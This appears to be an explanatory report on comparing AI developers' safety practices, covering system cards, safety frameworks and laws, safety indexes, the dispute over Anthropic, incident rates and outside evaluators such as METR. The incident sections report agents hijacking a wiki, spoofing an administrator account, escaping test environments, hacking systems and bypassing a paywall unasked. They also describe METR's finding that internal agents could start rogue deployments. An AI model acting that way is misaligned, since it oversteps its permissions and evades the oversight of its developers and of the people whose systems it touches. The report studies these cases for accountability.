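Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. The test is also too short to be precise, since a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points.

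None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. No company gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation or a concrete description of the results that would have changed its conclusion. The lack of a full account of elicitation is the most serious gap for comparing developers, because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. Reed and colleagues suggest that a company with good reason to keep such details secret could show them to an independent reviewer, who would publicly vouch for the method.

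These reports are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Their study is better evidence of what to look for in a system card than of which company writes the best ones today.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, grades companies on what they disclose. A company can score well on such an index and still behave badly, since it could publish complete and accurate results showing that its model is dangerous.

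### Frameworks and the laws that rely on them

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a good framework should contain. The company first decides how much risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets pairs of thresholds, so that when a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, the safeguards must reach a matching level. For example, a company might promise that if its model doubles novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task, it will not release the model until expert attackers have failed to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. If the company can't meet the safeguard threshold, it should pause.

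Laws now refer to these frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols.

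California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This kind of penalty could discourage specific promises, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a stated threshold. A company with no recorded violations may therefore have promised less. Minimum requirements for the content of a framework, like those in the EU's code, reduce this problem.

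A company may also have more than one framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for supplementing its main policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Comparisons of companies' promises should therefore state which document they use and whether it is legally enforceable.

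### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to grade companies on safety comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. It chose the companies partly by their rank on Arena. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies on the domains they each knew best.

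| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
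| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

The existential safety category covers how well a company is prepared to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The current harms category includes safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and the company's response to serious incidents.

Each letter has a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains:

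score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6

where each D is the reviewers' average grade in one domain. If four reviewers gave a company B, B, C+ and C for governance, its D for that domain would be (3.0 + 3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 4, or about 2.58. The reviewers chose for themselves how much each indicator in a domain should count. The six domains count equally, although one has ten indicators and three have only four.

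The letter grades in the table are less precise than the underlying scores. Anthropic's six grades average 2.55, below its published score of 2.66, and every other company's grades also average less than its published score. The institute therefore seems to round each domain's average down to a letter grade. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+, but the institute gives it a C in one place and a C+ in another.

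The ranking of Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud is almost meaningless. Alibaba has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, but it ranks lower because of differences that the letter grades don't show. If four reviewers graded a domain and one had changed a grade by a single step, such as from D to D+, the company's score would have moved by about 0.0125, which could reverse a gap of 0.01.

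Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much more robust. Its letter grade is higher in four domains and the same in the other two, and the institute says it leads in every domain except risk assessment. Both companies got a C+ there, so OpenAI's lead in that domain is less than 0.4 points. Even if the lead were that large, and the other domains were weighted equally, OpenAI would come first overall only if risk assessment carried more than half of the total weight. Anthropic's first place therefore doesn't depend much on how we weight the domains, but it does depend on the reviewers and the evidence they saw.

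The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed. A harsh reviewer would probably lower every company's grade and leave the order about the same, but a reviewer who cared mostly about one indicator, such as military use, could change the order. Publishing the grades without the reviewers' names would let readers check for this.

### Poor disclosure or poor practice

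The Future of Life Institute's safety index relies mainly on public information. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies say and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The index also leaves out some important practices. For example, it does not assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the answers also gave reviewers more to credit, and taking part in the survey was one of the 37 indicators. This alone could explain the 0.01 gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which did not.

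Suppose company A discloses enough to be judged on 30 of the 37 indicators and does well on 20, while company B can be judged on only 15 and does well on 12. If we count missing information as failure, A scores 20 and B scores 12. But A's true total could be anywhere from 20 to 27, and B's anywhere from 12 to 34. A government might still be right to count missing information as failure, because this encourages companies to disclose more, but the score then partly measures openness.

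Disclosure can also hurt a company's grade. Only OpenAI said how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models, and it reported that some of this testing ended only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess risks earlier. This is good advice, but competitors that did not report their timing may have done the same or worse.

Reviewers may interpret the same missing information differently. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no published whistleblowing policy and no reported cases of retaliation. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted the clean record. The institute also warns that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because regulation works differently in China, and gave reviewers a summary of the relevant rules.

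The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. They do not cover the models these companies offered by the end of the year, or anything the companies did in the meantime.

### The institute's own position

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies and also campaigns on AI policy. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is how the company engages with proposed safety laws. A company that opposes the policies the institute supports could therefore lose marks even if its models caused no more harm than a competitor's.

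These indicators are a small part of the index, and outside reviewers decide the grades. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers can disregard an indicator they disagree with, but nobody outside the institute can recalculate the score without it.

The institute's views don't seem to explain why Anthropic came first. In November, its chair, president and chief government affairs officer signed a public statement that Anthropic is not a safe company, as did David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers. If their opinions had distorted the grades, we would expect Anthropic to have done worse.

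### Grading frameworks with detailed criteria

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that thinks it deserves a higher score can point to the exact judgment it disputes, which it can't do with the confidential grades in the AI Safety Index.

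Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
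| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic's framework ranks first but is 20 points below the overall ceiling, so other companies must have made stronger commitments on a substantial share of the criteria.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive responsible for risk. Three other companies got 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median was zero.

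Detailed criteria make the scoring easier to check, but somebody still has to use judgment to choose the criteria, weight them and decide whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. SaferAI also scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company with mediocre commitments on every subject could outscore one with excellent commitments on half of them. An expert giving an overall grade could correct for this, but might also be influenced by the company's reputation.

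Neither method shows whether a company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and a company could act more carefully than its framework requires.

The two rankings are also not independent. For the safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though its own reviewers decided the grades. The fact that both rankings rate Anthropic's framework the strongest is therefore weaker support than two separate investigations would provide. SaferAI also based its 34% score on a version of Anthropic's policy that the company changed in February 2026.

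### The dispute over Anthropic's safety claim

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

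According to Constantin (2026), CAIS makes three charges against Anthropic in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

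The charge about pausing has the best independent support, because the AI Safety Index reports the same change. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges. Anthropic's retreat is therefore a reason to doubt that companies facing competition will keep their promises to pause, but not a reason to think Anthropic less safe than the other three.

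The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. The index's reviewers described Anthropic's policy engagement as generally positive, and OpenAI's and Google's as more hostile to regulation. Their evidence predates an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October and would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged that bill stronger than a competing one in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

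*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's response to critics in general. The company says it wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it proves that a careful developer can succeed commercially and so pushes others to compete on safety. Amodei had made a longer defence in October, in his reply to Calvin. He admitted some mistakes but argued that they were outweighed by actions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53 and its strong safeguards against biological misuse. He also argued that Anthropic has far more influence on other companies if its models are among the best.

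Much of the disagreement arises because "safe" can mean either safer than other companies or safe enough. The index supports the claim that Anthropic had better safety practices than the other eight companies, as far as outsiders could tell in June 2026, but not the claim that those practices were adequate. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, and one reviewer called its plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Mowshowitz says a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* warns against treating the grades as a certificate that a model is safe.

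The statement's signatories deny that Anthropic is safe. They don't claim that OpenAI or xAI is safer, so an index that ranks Anthropic first doesn't refute them. But they don't say what a safe company would have to do, and the number of signatories doesn't measure risk. The statement is most useful for challenging the assumption that ranking first proves a company is safe.

A company can also have the best practices and still be the one most likely to cause a disaster. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". For example, suppose that only one company will be the first to build a system that could escape human control. Company A has a 70% chance of being first and, if it is, a 10% chance of losing control. Its competitors together have a 30% chance of being first, and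 if one of them is, it has a 20% chance of losing control. The probability that A causes a disaster is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%, compared with 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, for all its competitors together.

The two sides disagree about how A's participation affects the risk at every company. In this invented example, the total risk is 13%. If A quit and a competitor was certain to build the system instead, the risk would rise to 20%, so A's participation makes everyone safer. But if competition from A makes every company hurry, A's participation could raise the risk at each of them. If it multiplied those risks by more than about 1.5, the world would be better off without A. Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on its participation lowering the risk at its competitors instead. The AI Safety Index can't settle this disagreement, because it grades each company separately and does not estimate how one company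 affects the others.

Some signatories also reject being safer than competitors as a sufficient justification. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than others. No measurement of a company's safety practices can resolve that question. Soares isn't sure of the answer, but argues that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

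### Disclosures that outsiders can check

Some disclosures give outsiders a way to find out that a company is wrong. Others show only that it has published or signed something.

| Disclosure | What outsiders can do with it | How a company could make it without behaving better |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each test question, with the model version, prompts, tools and number of runs | Recalculate the score, and repeat the test if the questions are public | Publish only the tests that went well |
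| Risk thresholds set before testing, with the safeguards each one requires | Check whether the company followed its own rule | Set the thresholds so high that no model reaches them |
| A behaviour specification and system prompts | Test whether the product behaves as described | Write a specification so loose that almost any answer fits |
| A dated list of changes to the safety framework, with reasons | See which commitments became weaker | List the changes and weaken the commitments anyway |
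| A policy protecting whistleblowers | Compare it with known cases | Publish the policy and still punish people who speak up |
| A signed pledge or completed survey | Confirm that the company signed or answered | Carry on as before |

Half of the ten indicators for information sharing in the AI Safety Index concern voluntary pledges, reports and surveys, though one of these, signing the EU's code of practice, brings real obligations. In the frameworks domain, reviewers gave four companies without safety frameworks some credit for signing relevant commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these commitments as generic. Raising a company's information-sharing grade from D to B- would add about 0.28 to its overall score, almost three-quarters of the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores. A company could make part of that improvement without changing how it trains, tests or releases a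 model.

A company's conduct towards whistleblowers can differ from its written policy. Reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They could do this only because the case had become public.

Outsiders can use disclosures to compare two developers only if both disclose the same information. If developer A publishes the results of every chemical and biological test it ran and developer B publishes only its three most reassuring results, A will probably look more dangerous. The companies should therefore agree on the tests and the reporting checklist before either sees its results, and report every result, including those from tests they abandoned. They should also state in advance which results would make them delay a release, so that anyone can see if a company gets such a result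 and still releases the model on schedule.

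## Incident records and outside access to developers

Incident records show what a developer's models did once people started using them, which published test results can leave out. They include failures that no tester had imagined. For example, in 2026, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that they also created an account that looked like an administrator's by replacing one letter of the name with a Cyrillic one. Incident records can also help show how often dangerous situations come up in real work, which propensity tests do not measure.

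### Turning reports into rates

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how often its models fail, how much people use them and how many of the failures the company notices. If N is the number of reported incidents, E is the exposure (the amount of use) and d is the share of incidents that the company detects and reports, then

estimated rate = N / (E × d)

Suppose company A reports 12 incidents in a billion sessions and detects 60% of them, while company B reports 6 in 200 million sessions and detects 30%. A's estimated rate is 12 / (1 × 0.6), or 20 per billion sessions. B's is 6 / (0.2 × 0.3), or 100 per billion. A has the better record although it reported twice as many incidents.

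Counts this small vary a lot by chance, but the 95% ranges don't overlap (about 10 to 35 per billion for A and 37 to 218 per billion for B), so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. An error in the detection shares could matter more. If A detected fewer than 12% of its incidents, its true rate would be higher than B's.

A company can estimate its detection share by comparing two independent ways of finding incidents. Suppose an automatic monitor found 10 of A's incidents and staff reported 4, of which the monitor had also found 2. The monitor caught half of what the staff reported, so its 10 incidents are probably about half of the total, or about 20 incidents in all. Together the two methods found 12 different incidents, or 60% of that total. This estimated share is rough because only two incidents were found by both methods, and it will be too high if both tend to find the same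 obvious cases.

A comparison of agents should probably count incidents per hour of work or per action rather than per session, because one session can be a single question and another can be an agent working all night. It should also separate incidents by severity, because a deleted draft and a hacked server should not count equally.

### What the databases and the laws count

Public databases do not supply the figures this calculation needs. The non-profit AI Incident Database accepts reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news reports and separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. Neither database systematically records how much people used the product involved. Both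 also depend heavily on the press, and a journalist is more likely to write about a failure of ChatGPT than about the same failure of an obscure chatbot.

Legally required reports depend less on publicity but cover fewer kinds of events. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer must say whether the incident involved internal use, but not how much the model is used. The state will publish only anonymised, combined information, which can't be used to compare companies.

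In the EU, developers that signed the code of practice for general-purpose models have five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If an agent broke into a website and nobody was hurt, its developer might have to report the incident to the AI Office but not to California authorities.

### Candour and poor conduct can look alike

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. One of the OpenAI incidents involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about it to the US Senate in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also confirmed that Claude, without being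 asked, had bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia during an internal project.

The European Commission responded by asking both companies how they test and contain their models, The Next Web reported in October, citing Euronews. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month.

The Commission has good reason to ask about hacking. But if a competitor's agents did the same things and the competitor never noticed or never said so, it would have a clean record and no investigators, and a ranking by known incidents would put it first. Outside testing has a similar effect, since a model that nobody tests can't add incidents from testing to its developer's record. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, for example, is on Anthropic's record because it happened during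 the UK institute's test.

Incident dates help distinguish candid developers from careless or secretive ones. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident many months before it became public, so the disclosure is weak evidence of candour. A useful record would include when each incident happened, when the developer noticed it, when it told the people affected and whether an outsider found it first. If outsiders find most of a developer's incidents, the developer either detects few of them or doesn't report what it detects.

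### What each level of access can support

Outsiders can check a company's record only if they can see more than the public can.

| Access | What an outsider can do with it | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Test the released product as often as the budget allows, without permission | How the current product performs, behaves and resists attack |
| Early access | Test a model before its release | What that version can do, in time for the developer to act on it |
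| Reasoning traces | Look for cheating, deliberate underperformance and signs that the model recognised a test | Whether a score reflects ability and ordinary conduct |
| A version without safeguards | Give the model tasks that it would normally refuse | What someone could do with the model after defeating its safeguards |
| Internal logs | Count incidents and use, and reconstruct what happened | Incident rates, and how models behave in the company's own work |
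| Staff and internal documents | Ask what the company tested, knew and decided | Whether it followed its own rules and described its evidence fairly |

The public interface is the only level of access that doesn't require a developer's cooperation. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, and outsiders can run the same test on every company's public products.

Early access is often short, and the model may still be unfinished. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by the US and UK AI safety institutes in December 2024, reports tests of a version that had trouble using tools. The institutes adapted their agents to help it recover from errors, and they made no claims about other versions. Either institute's hacking results alone would have given a misleading impression of whether o1 was ahead. It solved 45% of the US institute's 40 challenges,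 against 35% for the best of the other OpenAI and Anthropic models tested, but 36% of the UK institute's apprentice-level challenges, against 46% for the best of the others. The institutes warned that smaller differences might be within the margin of error.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in the results, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But METR would have needed access to OpenAI's records to verify the answers.

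Reviewers with deeper access tend to find more faults, so developers' faults can be compared only if the access was equal. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a second person from Redwood Research, that also found a number of vulnerabilities. These results can't be used to rank the two companies, because the systems and the teams differed. A company that refused such an exercise would have no vulnerabilities reported from one.

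### Four companies, one evaluator

METR has come closest to giving several developers the same inspection. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the two agreed on which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

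METR examined whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says METR's report documents 44 incidents inside the companies. To rank the companies on incidents, readers would need to know how many each company had, how much it used its agents, and what share of incidents it detected.

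METR says it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusion, and it let companies remove supporting details without always telling the reader. These omissions may have done little harm to a conclusion about the whole industry, but they would do more harm to a comparison, because a detail that hardly affects the overall risk can still distinguish two companies.

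Any participant could also have left the pilot without METR announcing it. The four named companies stayed, but a company that disliked its private report could have left and been omitted from the public one. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly accountable.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

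METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Using models from all developers, METR found a speedup of only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The published figures do not show which explanation is right, though the answer would matter a great deal for a comparison of developers.

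Readers can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason as protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check would have been useful evidence about the company's priorities, but dropping it doesn't show that the answer was embarrassing, because METR had not reached a conclusion.

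The access let METR compare what Anthropic said publicly with what it had written privately. In August, the company's public report described a large speedup from AI, but of less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was accurate on Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

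### Models that the public never gets

Tests tied to a release miss models that a company uses only internally, or uses for months before selling them. METR therefore proposes assessing each company at regular intervals, whatever it has released. Its proposal for informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI has three parts:

1. **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse conduct.
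2. **Control:** whether internal agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
3. **Acceleration:** how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

The study at Anthropic covered only acceleration. At the same level of effort, covering all three parts at four companies would take about 330 person-weeks, or more than six years of one person's time. METR could probably afford this, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it would have to repeat the work often enough to keep up with new models.

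Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Published evidence would let other scientists reach their own conclusions and would also expose evaluators who go easy on a company. This argument is strong for comparisons between developers, because two evaluators can call quite different risks "low". Current practice is far from what Cotra recommends, as the redactions at Anthropic show.

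### Who pays, who chooses and who can veto

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access and tokens. It therefore depends less on developers' money than Arena, which sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. But METR can't do its most valuable work unless companies give it access, and it says the need for good relations affected how it designed the four-company exercise. In the later study, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

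In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but unlike those supervisors, METR has no legal powers.

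The objection about power is the strongest of these. Despite its ties to Anthropic, METR (2026) wrote in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. But an evaluator that compares companies must be about equally independent of each one. An evaluator with many friends at Anthropic and none at xAI could be honest about both and still give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt more often.

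Developers' power over publication has varied from one METR project to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Refuse to approve the report | METR says no conclusions changed |
| Four-company exercise | Remove its own non-public information, or leave unannounced | Some supporting details disappeared |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
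| Study of acceleration at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published with nothing removed, although Anthropic could have vetoed all of it. The review drew on a single company document, while the study of acceleration used some of Anthropic's most sensitive data. The contract terms alone are therefore a poor guide to how much evidence will be withheld from the public.

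In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Dmytro Syzov (2026), of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms are better, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily, and comparing developers would require its competitors to accept the same ones.

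Government institutes don't depend on developers for funding, and they can draw on secret expertise. National Security Agency specialists helped with the US hacking tests of o1. But the institutes had limited time with o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release. The UK institute did not publish its biology results. A government body can also have a stake in the outcome. The UK institute ran the test that caused the Mythos 5 incident and then had to report on it.

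Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan who say the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body could make comparisons much easier if it got its members to use one definition of an incident, report exposure and give evaluators equal access. It could also set standards that its founders already meet and their competitors don't. Outsiders could better judge whether the standards favor the founders if the body published its drafts, let people without ties to the founders vote on them, and gave evaluators the right to publish results when a founder fails to meet a standard.
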